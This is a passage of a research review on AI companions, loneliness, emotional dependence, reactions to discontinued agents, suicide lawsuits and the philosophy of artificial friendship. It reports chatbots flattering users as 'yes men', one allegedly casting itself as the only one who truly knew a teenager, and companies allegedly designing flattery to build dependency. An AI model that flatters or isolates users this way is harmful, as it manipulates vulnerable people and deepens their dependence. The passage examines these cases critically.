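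The stronger claim is that a companion does more harm to an isolated person than to a well-connected one. The researchers could look for this directly in the first Character.AI survey, and they found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between small networks and low well-being. They did not test the claim in the follow-up, which lists loneliness and offline support among the topics for future studies.

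Several other studies point in the opposite direction. Among older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was largest among people with few human ties. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Both findings are correlations, and reverse causation could make the companions look more helpful than they are. Among isolated people, those with the energy to try a new app may already have been doing better.

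A study of severely lonely college students in China is harder to explain in that way, because it compared Replika with the usual psychological support activities. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that loneliness fell more among the students who used Replika, with improvements after one, three and five months. They also became less socially anxious and more confident in social situations, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot had replaced other people. But these students lived among thousands of potential friends. A housebound person might gain as much relief and have far fewer chances to use the new confidence.

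Results over a longer period were less encouraging. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined two years of Reddit data with interviews. The researchers concluded that seeking emotional support from an AI companion can pull people away from important human relationships in the long term. Attached users are the most likely to post, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

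A companion could narrow the gap in loneliness between isolated and well-connected people while widening the gap in human contact, so the findings also depend on which inequality is measured. The Guangzhou figures would fit this pattern, but that survey took place only once. To test this possibility, researchers would have to offer companions at random to people with many and with few human ties, and measure both loneliness and human contact for at least a year. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that research on severely lonely people is urgent because companies may start offering them these products before anyone knows whether the products help.

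## How emotional dependence develops, and what happens when the agent changes

In studies that followed people for months, few reported severe problems with an agent, so the evidence on serious dependence comes mostly from interviews, users' own conversations and lawsuits. Companies have unintentionally added to this evidence by changing or closing agents that people had grown attached to.

### Reliance, attachment and dependence

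Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and to manage their feelings. They don't see this as a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces people's autonomy, for example because people let the AI make decisions that matter to them.

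Attachment is a bond with a particular companion. De Freitas lists four signs of it: people try to stay close to the companion, suffer when separated from it, go to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with other things. A child's bond with a parent normally has all four, so attachment isn't a disorder.

Emotional dependence means needing the agent for comfort so much that its absence distresses the user or its use crowds out other things. Distress alone is ambiguous, because it is also a sign of ordinary attachment, as when people cry over the death of a dog. It is more worrying if the user has also stopped sleeping properly or seeing friends.

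| | How researchers measure it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How often people turn to the agent for support | Whether this does any harm |
| Attachment | Which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best shows the relationship | Whether the user is also close to other people |
| Dependence | Salience, tolerance and withdrawal | Whether the user wants to stop |

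The terms in the last row are also used in addiction research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines salience as an activity dominating someone's thinking and behaviour, tolerance as needing more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal as feeling bad when it stops or suddenly decreases. Another questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates emotional dependence from needing an AI for tasks. A programmer who can't work when ChatGPT is down would score highly only on the second.

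### From a convenient listener to a painful absence

Users' accounts suggest that dependence typically starts with the agent's availability. As Shi and colleagues point out, people often want support late at night, during work or just after a quarrel, when friends are asleep, busy or on the other side of the quarrel.

Next, people disclose more. The Reddit users Huang and colleagues studied valued being able to talk without being judged and without owing anything in return. Psychologists have long thought that people grow closer by revealing things about themselves, and reveal more as they grow closer. A chatbot that never seems shocked or bored makes it easy to reveal things.

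The chatbot usually validates what its user says. Two people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) called their companions "yes men" and said they had to ask explicitly for criticism. A third observed that a companion has only its user's account of events, so it can reinforce a distorted view of them. Someone who tells a chatbot about a row with her husband will probably get sympathy based on her side alone.

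Then the chats become a habit. De Freitas summarises interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked, while others talked to it at lunch or before bed. By this stage, an outage or an update can hurt users.

Some users also come to feel responsible for the agent. In an early study of what Replika users wrote on Reddit, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) found that dependence involved "role-taking", which *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) explains as users feeling that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to. Replika was much worse at conversation then, but the pattern has persisted. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. De Freitas argues that such users find it doubly hard to leave, because they would lose a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to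 need them.

This path to dependence is pieced together from different people's memories. It looks more inevitable than it is because researchers studying dependence mostly interview people who became dependent. Many others presumably find a chatbot convenient for a while and then lose interest.

Hwang and colleagues came closer to observing a relationship form by asking 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw the two quite differently, but from the third week they began to see the new chatbot more like their own companion. Participants who saw their own companion in a certain way also tended to see the new chatbot that way. This suggests that users bring part of the relationship with them and might rebuild it with another agent. Four conversations are too few to show whether they would come to depend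 on the new chatbot.

### Starting with a task

Shi and colleagues argue that most people begin getting emotional support from AI without intending to, much as coworkers become friends. Someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is, gets a kind reply, and is a little more likely to confide in it next time. They also argue that each good experience makes it more of an effort to go back to humans, who are sometimes tired or busy.

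There is decent evidence that people who use AI for companionship often did not start out looking for a companion. Many members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners had not been looking for one, and even the regular users of companion chatbots in Liu and colleagues' survey had mostly started for other reasons.

For the second part, Shi and colleagues use the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

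The researchers assigned topics at random, so the conversations probably did cause the shift. But some people were told to discuss personal matters every day, so the group that could choose its topics freely is a better model of ordinary use. That group's preference for humans fell by only about half as much. The researchers also recorded what people said they would prefer, which may differ from whom they call when something goes wrong.

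Someone can come to prefer a chatbot for certain conversations without becoming dependent on it. In the same trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who could choose their topics, although heavier users were more dependent.

### What people write to their companions

Questionnaires rely on users noticing and admitting their own dependence. Nguyen and colleagues instead read conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In November 2026 they published a taxonomy of 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm, meaning bad outcomes that arise within or through the relationship with the AI. They kept the two lists separate to check how often reliance and harm occurred together.

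After excluding pure storytelling, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators coded each conversation. At least one behaviour from the first list appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% does not mean that most users were dependent, because it includes many mild behaviours. The most widespread, found in 58 conversations, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one user was counted for asking the chatbot about its life as a spy. Sixteen conversations contained what the researchers call emotional dependence, or looking to the AI itself for comfort. In five, users suggested that they had no need to talk to anyone else, and in one there was a sign of compulsive return. Five conversations contained 61% of all the coded messages, so a few people accounted for most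 of the behaviour.

The harms varied just as much. One of the 12 people had just met a character, disliked its sense of humour and turned down its offer of friendship. Another was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. A man who had told Replika about his wife's affair was furious when it responded by asking for his name.

Nguyen and colleagues found that dependence and negative emotions were the harms that most often occurred alongside overreliance. Part of this overlap comes from the definitions, because the taxonomy lists dependence in some form as both an overreliance behaviour and a harm. Emotional dependence as a behaviour occurred with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency. The conversations also can't show whether the overreliance or the harm came first. Half of the donated histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours.

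The sample includes only people willing to let researchers read their intimate chats, so its percentages don't apply to users in general. A company's own records are better for estimating those. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

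The gap between 0.15% and 63.2% mostly reflects different users and different thresholds. OpenAI looked for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and most of its users never talk to ChatGPT for company. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimate considerably. Its figure also misses anyone who is dependent but doesn't show it in writing that week. The company said an update had cut inadequate replies in these conversations by about 80%, but that figure measures how ChatGPT behaves, not how many people rely on it.

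### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

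In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). Because only four of these posts came before the update, the data are compatible with anything from a twofold to a fourteenfold increase. The mood of the posts is better evidence. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022.

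The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five really were about sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost their Replika. But many users were simply angry customers. After the change, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times as many as mentioned mental health.

Posts can't show how many users suffered. The number of posts per day quadrupled, so part of the change in tone may come from different people posting. *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the rise in mental health posts as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues themselves say that comparing posts can't establish causation, and they ran experiments to do that.

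In one of these, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn it much more (51 out of 100) than those who imagined no change (8). If users could switch back to the old version, expected mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. In another experiment, people expected to mourn even after an improvement, one that made their companion so capable that it was in love with 600 other users at the same time.

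These results show what people think they would feel. Participants in the short experiments on loneliness were often wrong about how 15 minutes with a chatbot would affect them, and people may be no better at predicting grief.

In a survey, 120 Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app or car, but to mourn Replika more. Only a pet had a higher mourning score, at 75 compared with 64 for Replika. Replika's chief executive helped to advertise the survey in the app's official forums, where devoted users gather, so casual users would probably mourn less.

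### When services close

Soulmate, a companion app, closed in 2023 with about a week's notice. One user, whom Scientific American calls Mike, lost a companion named Anne and told the researcher Jaime Banks, "I hope she can come back". Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. The answers are detailed and believable, but Banks had no measurements from before the closure to compare them with.

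*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern across 30 changes that companies made between 2023 and 2026. Eleven of these removed a companion or a whole service. One was Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, whose maker shut down after a funding round collapsed. For 19 of the changes, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, and used unrelated forums to adjust for other events.

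After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. If 20 posts in 1,000 had expressed anxiety before, about 22 would do so afterwards. Suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the uncertainty interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Stress declined over the following days.

Loneliness did not clearly rise on average after the agent changed. It rose 35% more (interval 3% to 77%) when the change took away something users needed to keep the relationship going than when it only made the companion worse or less convenient to reach. It also rose more when the company offered no help, such as a way to export old conversations. This would be expected if the agent had been relieving users' loneliness and losing the agent brought it back.

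The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update, since Do and colleagues left out most changes that drew no visible complaints. The method also measures only the language people use. Their software learned to recognise suicidal expression from posts in a forum for suicidal users, and someone who writes that a company killed his girlfriend may use many of the same words without being in danger himself.

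### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, yet its withdrawal caused a similar reaction. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. According to The Guardian, the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model permanently on 13 February, giving users two weeks' notice.

Most of the evidence on how people felt when a model changed is anecdotal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects posts by users who said they were grieving or had lost a friend. One regretted not getting to say goodbye. A person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said her biggest concern was "how dependent I am emotionally on GPT", and that everyone had been in shock when the model disappeared. Some people seem to first notice how much they need the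 agent when the model changes.

De Freitas reports a comparison of Reddit posts after the Replika change and after ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, wrote more about poor mental health and more often described a total loss of their companion. This is unsurprising, since many people on a ChatGPT forum use it for code and essays. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

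These events are strong evidence that some people are attached to an agent, because they protested without being asked. They are weaker evidence of harmful dependence. A month of sadness after losing a companion could be ordinary grief, and researchers would have to follow the same people to find out who recovered and who stopped working or eating. We also can't tell from these events whether users would have been better off never having had the companion. Zhao and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely without AI assistants, but most of them had used the assistants for work rather than company.

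### Deaths and lawsuits

In the gravest cases, families say that an agent contributed to a death. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, and his mother sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of her complaint, he had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused his death.

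Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family told the US Senate, in testimony described by Shi and colleagues, that the chatbot had gradually presented itself as the one who knew him best. It told him his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denies in court that ChatGPT caused his death.

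Many others have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother sued in 2026, blaming ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed another case in October. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) says his case is one of 33 that a California court is handling together. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

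Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also filed separate cases against the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. The states also say that OpenAI intended its products' flattery and imitated emotion to keep users engaged and build dependency.

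So far these are allegations. Both sides choose which parts of long conversations to quote, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. Not every case concerns dependence, since a conversation can do harm without any lasting bond. Habib's father, for example, objects to what ChatGPT told his son about suffering in discussions of philosophy.

### People who say an agent helped them survive

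Other users believe that an agent helped keep them alive. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika when it ran on a much older model. These students were lonelier than most. De Freitas reports that 3% of them, about 30 people, said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives.

The students' accounts deserve the same scrutiny as the lawsuits. The students may be right, but they can't know what they would have done without Replika. Some might have called a friend or a helpline. Surveys also miss people who have died, and lawsuits over deaths leave out anyone whom a chatbot saved.

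Sometimes one person's story supports both sides. The woman who felt guilty for neglecting her companion had also told it that it had saved her life. Later she complained that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back.

Such cases show that an agent can matter a great deal to someone in crisis, but not how often it helps or harms. More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. If about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT weekly, tens of thousands of those deaths would be among its users even if it had no effect. An agent that prevented or caused several hundred deaths a year would change the number of suicides among its users by only about 1%, and nobody could detect this by collecting stories. Researchers would need to use health records and companies' usage data to compare people who confide in a chatbot with equally troubled people who don't.

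## Whether artificial company is good company

Even if researchers knew how many deaths agents had prevented or caused, they would not know whether an agent's company is worth having. People can enjoy company that is bad for them. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom says that AIs lack kindness and compassion but act as if they had them, which is enough to make them appealing as close companions. Whether such company is also good depends partly on facts, such as whether people who talk to chatbots neglect their friends, and partly on what makes a life go well, which trials cannot determine.

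### What friendship requires

Much of the debate starts from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds of friendship. In a friendship of utility, people value what they get from each other, such as lifts to work. In a friendship of pleasure, they enjoy doing something together, as tennis partners do. A virtue friendship is based on "mutual good will and well-wishing", a definition *Are friends electric?* quotes from the philosopher John Danaher.

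In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often set for virtue friendship. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, see each other as equals, and spend time together in many different situations. He adds that this is an ideal and that many human friendships fall well short of it.

Present-day chatbots do fairly well on variety, because they can talk about almost anything and people can use them anywhere on a phone. Sharing and honesty are harder for them, since a chatbot can't share a user's interests if it has none of its own, and it misrepresents itself if it tells a user that it missed her. According to *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, most researchers think that current and foreseeable robots can't be virtue friends.

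Bloom thinks a companion should also be free to refuse. In *Will AI cure loneliness?* (2025), he tells the neuroscientist David Eagleman about meeting friends for drinks that evening, all of them having chosen each other's company. A chatbot doesn't choose his company, and Bloom finds its attention no more satisfying than a light that comes on when he flips the switch.

Freedom to refuse can't be essential to all good company, though. A dog in a flat did not choose its owner and can't leave, yet many people find dogs excellent company. But a dog does have wants of its own. Sparrow and Sparrow's paper on robots in aged care, *In the hands of machines?* (2006), argues that relationships are absorbing because of such wants. Friends and pets make unpredictable and often inconvenient demands, whereas something entirely under our control is a thing and not a potential friend.

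Companies sell robot pets as less trouble than real ones, but a robot has little independence if its owner can switch it off whenever it becomes a nuisance. Designers can program a robot to sulk, and Bloom imagines a chatbot that tells its user at three in the morning to go back to sleep. But the chatbot would still have no wants of its own, and the company would have added a little resistance to keep customers interested.

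### An agent with nothing to give or risk

Another objection is that sympathy matters partly because the person offering it gives something up. A colleague who sits up all night with someone in hospital loses sleep, and she also shows that she would probably come again. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy changes people's expectations of closeness and future commitment, but has less effect when it takes little effort or is automated. A chatbot gives up nothing by being kind. Its user can't infer from tonight's message how it will behave next month, because that depends on the company that runs it, as Replika's users discovered.

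Sparrow and Sparrow go further, arguing that caring for someone includes wiping away their tears or crying with them, and that these gestures make sense only between beings who share the same frailties.

Danaher replies that we have no access to our human friends' inner lives either. We judge from their behaviour whether they share our values and care about us. If a robot behaved just as a friend does, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. In the IEET article, he thought robots did not yet perform well enough. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (Danaher, 2019) argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends.

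This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of an inner life from machines but not from people. However, it draws a conclusion about what a friend is from how we recognise one. Suppose a man learns that for 20 years his mother has been paying his closest friend to spend time with him. The friend behaved faultlessly, yet most people would say the man had lost something, because he had wanted his friend to like him.

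Danaher could answer that taking the money was also behaviour, and the man hadn't seen all of it. But then a robot would have to match a friend in everything we could find out about it, including how and why a company built it. Chatbots do worse on that test because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing how caring people write, so they would produce caring sentences whether or not they felt anything.

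In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Robert Sparrow (2002), who also wrote the aged-care paper with Linda Sparrow, defends the view that dogs have real emotions by pointing out that anyone who doubts it could doubt other people's emotions in the same way. Danaher makes a similar argument for robots, so Sparrow needs evidence besides behaviour to accept dogs and exclude robots. He has some, since dogs share an evolutionary history with us. Whether an agent feels anything is therefore a factual question, even if nobody knows how to answer it conclusively, but whether it has to feel anything to be good company is a question of value.

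Danaher also has a more modest reply, which is harder to reject. Even if artificial agents can't be virtue friends, people can have friendships of utility or pleasure with them, which need not be mutual. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* similarly argues that friendship comes in degrees, and that some degree of it with robots is possible now. Some philosophers find such accounts watered-down. That complaint is fair if the aim is to show that a robot is a friend in the full sense, but few people expect full friendship from every companion, such as a tennis partner.

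Danaher points out that a tennis partner could lie about his job and family without spoiling the tennis, while the same lies would ruin a virtue friendship. Someone who takes the modest view and treats a companion app as a pleasant pastime therefore has less to lose when its developer changes it than someone who believes the companion loves her.

### Whether the comfort depends on deception

Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". When Sparrow wrote his 2002 paper, researchers and journalists were proposing such robots as company for lonely old people. Companies still propose robots for this purpose. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) reports that Tombot is seeking US Food and Drug Administration approval for a robot dog called Jennie.

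Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

- The most important benefits of having a pet, such as feeling loved, depend on the animal's having feelings.
- A robot has no feelings, so anyone who gets these benefits from one must believe, consciously or not, that it does.
- People want to be loved, and merely believing that they are loved does not make their lives better.
- It is therefore wrong to design a robot so that people will form this false belief.

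He blames the makers more than the owners, who break only a weak duty to see the world as it is. Sparrow and Sparrow add that deceiving people to make them happy treats them as objects to manipulate.

Both papers argue that people want more than pleasant beliefs, using a thought experiment about a machine that simulates a better life. In Sparrow's version, we connect our grandparents to a virtual world of parties, ballroom dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing. Sparrow again puts the objective elements of welfare ahead of happiness in *Robots in aged care* (2015).

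The obvious reply is that users know they are talking to a machine. Participants in Data & Society's study *All the Lonely People* often began by saying that the chatbot wasn't real and didn't think or feel, though they regarded their own feelings as genuine. Sparrow anticipated this reply, arguing that people who know their pet is a robot and still love it as they would a real animal must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs.

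That is a psychological claim, and Sparrow offers little evidence for it. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses work on fiction to explain such feelings differently. People cry at a character's death without believing, even subconsciously, that the actor is dead. A Lancaster University text describes a similar argument by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who compares companion robots to children's dolls and teddy bears. The experiments in which people felt heard by a chatbot they knew to be software also suggest that people can be comforted without being mistaken about what the chatbot is.

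The comparison with fiction has limits. Unlike a film, a chatbot has no set ending and can ask the user how she slept. The woman who felt guilty for neglecting her companion seems to have believed, at least sometimes, that it had needs. Someone with dementia may be unable to keep in mind that the robot is a robot. Even a user who knows she is talking to software can still half believe it when it tells her it was worried about her.

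The deception objection therefore applies to some users and designs, but not to artificial company in general. Sparrow's claim that people want real love still holds, and it gives a lonely man good reason to prefer a friend to a chatbot, but not to refuse the chatbot if he has no illusions about it and no friend to call. Sparrow and Sparrow come close to conceding this when they compare an undeceived person's enjoyment of a robot to having an interesting view from the window, which is a poor substitute for human contact but may be better than no view.

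### The case for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether software can feel empathy. It argues that people do better when they feel understood and cared for, that ChatGPT is good at producing this feeling, and that humans are unreliable at it because they get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these weaknesses.

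Those were the researchers' own informal tests, and impartiality, which we want in a judge, is an odd virtue in a companion. If we were getting divorced, we would be disappointed by a sister who felt equally sorry for both sides. Inzlicht and colleagues recognise that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular. They also think it would be dishonest to offer empathic AI without telling users where the empathy comes from.

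Bloom, who co-wrote the article, has since said that people hated it and that he has some sympathy with the objections. In Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship*, he limits the AI's advantage to short-term interactions, which fits the results of the longer trials. Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi argue that human and AI empathy each have advantages that depend on the situation, and they decline to rank the two.

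### What easy company does to other relationships

Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, is more concerned about an agent's effect on other people than on its user. She argues that easy company from machines lowers what people expect of each other.

Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) make a similar prediction in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend may respond with unwelcome advice. If a chatbot offers sympathy without either drawback, people will stop asking each other for it and stop giving it. Shi and colleagues add that people may lose practice in the skills that close relationships need. In *The Normative Side of Building Friendship with AI Companions*, Yoldas (2023) fears that social norms will change, which could affect even people who never use a companion.

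Inzlicht and colleagues share some of these worries. They suggest that people who let AI express concern on their behalf might become worse at doing it themselves, much as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose their sense of direction. They also fear that a friend's limited patience will look worse compared with a chatbot's unlimited patience.

That last fear is almost the opposite of Turkle's. Someone used to a tireless listener might demand more patience from her friends, or she might stop expecting any from them. Either could damage a friendship, but researchers who asked about her expectations would find a rise in the first case and a fall in the second. Higher expectations can also be good. A woman whose husband has mocked her for years may realise, after civil conversations with a chatbot, that she deserves better treatment.

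Danaher thinks robots could improve human friendships. When one person cares for another, they are rarely equals, because one depends on the other's goodwill. If a robot took over some of the care, they could meet on a more equal footing. A son who no longer had to check his father's pills might also have time to play chess with him. The argument is plausible for a robot that does chores, but less so for an agent that provides conversation, because conversation is one of the things the son was supposed to have more time for.

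All these predictions can be tested, but there is still little evidence. The trials that found shifts in people's preferences and social satisfaction lasted only a few weeks, too short to show whether any friendships got worse.

### Loneliness as a useful pain

Bloom calls loneliness awful but doesn't want to abolish it. He says that, like hunger, it exists to make people look for something they need, which is also the idea behind the displacement prediction. He adds that other people improve us. A man who tells a boring story sees his listener's attention wander, and tells a better one next time. Awkward and inconsiderate teenagers learn from how others react, and Bloom thinks this makes them better people as well as better company. A chatbot that praises every story takes away both the loneliness that makes people seek company and the reactions that help them improve.

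Eagleman objects that companies could design chatbots differently. A chatbot could tell a teenager that his remark was hurtful, and he could make his worst mistakes in private before trying again with people. Bloom, who recalls being awkward with girls himself, agrees that this might help. But he wonders what would happen if practising were more fun than real life, and whether people would choose a chatbot that criticised them. Even if we could predict what customers will do, we would still have to judge whether becoming a more considerate person is worth several lonely years. Someone living through those years might judge that differently from a professor looking back.

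Loneliness also helps only people who can act on it, just as hunger doesn't help someone locked in a room without food. Bloom therefore makes an exception for people with no real prospect of human company. He imagines an 80-year-old with dementia who lives in an institution, has no visitors and can't afford to pay for company. He thinks it would be "monstrous" to withhold a chatbot from this person if it could be a satisfying companion.

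Bloom compares chatbots to opiates, which doctors give to dying patients in terrible pain but would not give to a 17-year-old with a sore back. He admits that there is no clear line between the two cases. He also says that loneliness is most severe in adolescents and the very old, so the people he most wants to protect from chatbots are suffering about as much as the people he would most readily give them to.

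### Better than nothing

Bloom's exception applies only when there is no alternative, and Sparrow and Sparrow think people are too quick to assume there is none. They object to asking older people whether they would prefer a robot carer to no carer, because there are other options, such as shorter visits from a human, more expensive human care or a change in public spending. They also expect care homes to use robots to replace staff, whose wages made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes when they wrote. Even a cleaning robot could do harm, because some residents get much of their human contact from cleaners.

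Old people could be left with only robots for company even if Danaher is right that it is fanciful to think anyone will force this on them. A council might stop paying for visits because its residents now have talking robots. The robot would then be better than nothing, but only because the council had removed the alternative.

The same conversation can be good or bad company depending on what it replaces. An agent might talk to each of three people for half an hour at nine every night, asking about their day, remembering yesterday's troubles and being reliably kind. One is a housebound widower, another is a first-year student in a university hall, and the third is a traveller away from home for a week.

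| User | If the chat replaces | The likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Widower | Television | He gains some company and loses little |
| Widower | His daughter's phone call | He loses the best conversation of his day |
| Student | Scrolling in bed | She may feel better and loses little |
| Student | An evening in the shared kitchen | She misses people who are also looking for friends |
| Traveller | Hotel television | He has a pleasanter week |
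| Traveller | A call home | His partner misses him slightly more |

The widower has the strongest case for using the agent, but he doesn't entirely control what it replaces. His daughter may phone less often because she knows he has company in the evenings. He would then lose her calls even though he never preferred the agent to her.

A single evening matters very little for the student, but repeated evenings do harm because her neighbours will have formed their groups by the spring. She also has a better alternative in her classmates, as the trial with first-year students suggests. The stakes are low for the traveller either way, since his loneliness will end when he gets home.

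Knowing what the agent replaces would settle most of the argument about the student and the traveller, but not quite settle the widower's case. Suppose his chats replace only television, his daughter phones as often as before, and he knows he is talking to software but is happier for the chats. Inzlicht and colleagues could count this as a clear gain. Sparrow would rate the chats about the same as a better television, because he doesn't think feeling cared for is worth much when nobody cares.

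Sparrow and Sparrow proposed testing their view by asking older people in a deliberative poll, in which a representative group hears from roboticists and their critics, considers realistic alternatives and then votes. They thought it highly unlikely that such a group would approve most of the uses of robots that researchers had proposed for aged care. The vote would show whether the people who are supposed to benefit share the philosophers' objections, though it could not settle what makes a life go well.

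## Whether designers should encourage companionship, and what the rules require

Designers have to decide how companionable an agent should be, even though people haven't settled what makes a life go well. They can forbid companionship by having the agent decline personal conversation. They can allow it without encouraging it, or offer it as an option that users switch on. They can also promote it by having the agent start conversations, claim to miss people and ask them to come back.

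### Forbid, allow, offer or promote

The case for forbidding AI companionship is strongest for children, and at least one company has partly accepted it. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, according to *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions. A ban for adults would take away a comfort that many use without apparent harm, and it would be hard to enforce. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their four-week trial, 33% said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support during the previous year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% an AI designed for companionship, so closing the companion apps would leave most of this use untouched. If general-purpose assistants did not allow any personal conversation, they could not help someone who asked how to comfort a bereaved friend.

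If designers allow companionship without encouraging it, an agent may still become a companion without anyone at the company having decided to build one. Companies typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and people find warm models most appealing at first. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale.

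Offering companionship as an option respects adults' choices. The same person may want a confidant in the evening and a plain assistant at work. However, the option can change what people want. In the trial, people who had a warm AI for a month ended up keener to seek AI companionship in future than people who had a cold one, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't invalidate their choice, since people who join a choir also come to want more singing, but it makes continued use weak evidence that the option was good for them.

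Encouraging companionship makes most sense for very isolated people, who may never find the right setting in a menu. If a talking robot doesn't start the conversation, a withdrawn 85-year-old may not talk to it for weeks. But companies rarely encourage companionship only among such people. They also have a conflict of interest, because companion apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when people keep using them.

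The strength of the conflict depends on how the app makes money. A subscriber who chats for ten minutes a day pays as much as one who chats for five hours, and costs less to serve. Companies have a stronger incentive to prolong conversations when their apps show adverts or charge for extra messages.

For adults, an option that stays off until they choose it seems the best of the four on present evidence. It lets people feel relief after a chat without pushing them towards an attachment that has brought no measurable lasting benefit. A care service could reasonably promote an agent to people with almost no human contact if it also tracked changes in their visits and phone calls.

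### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

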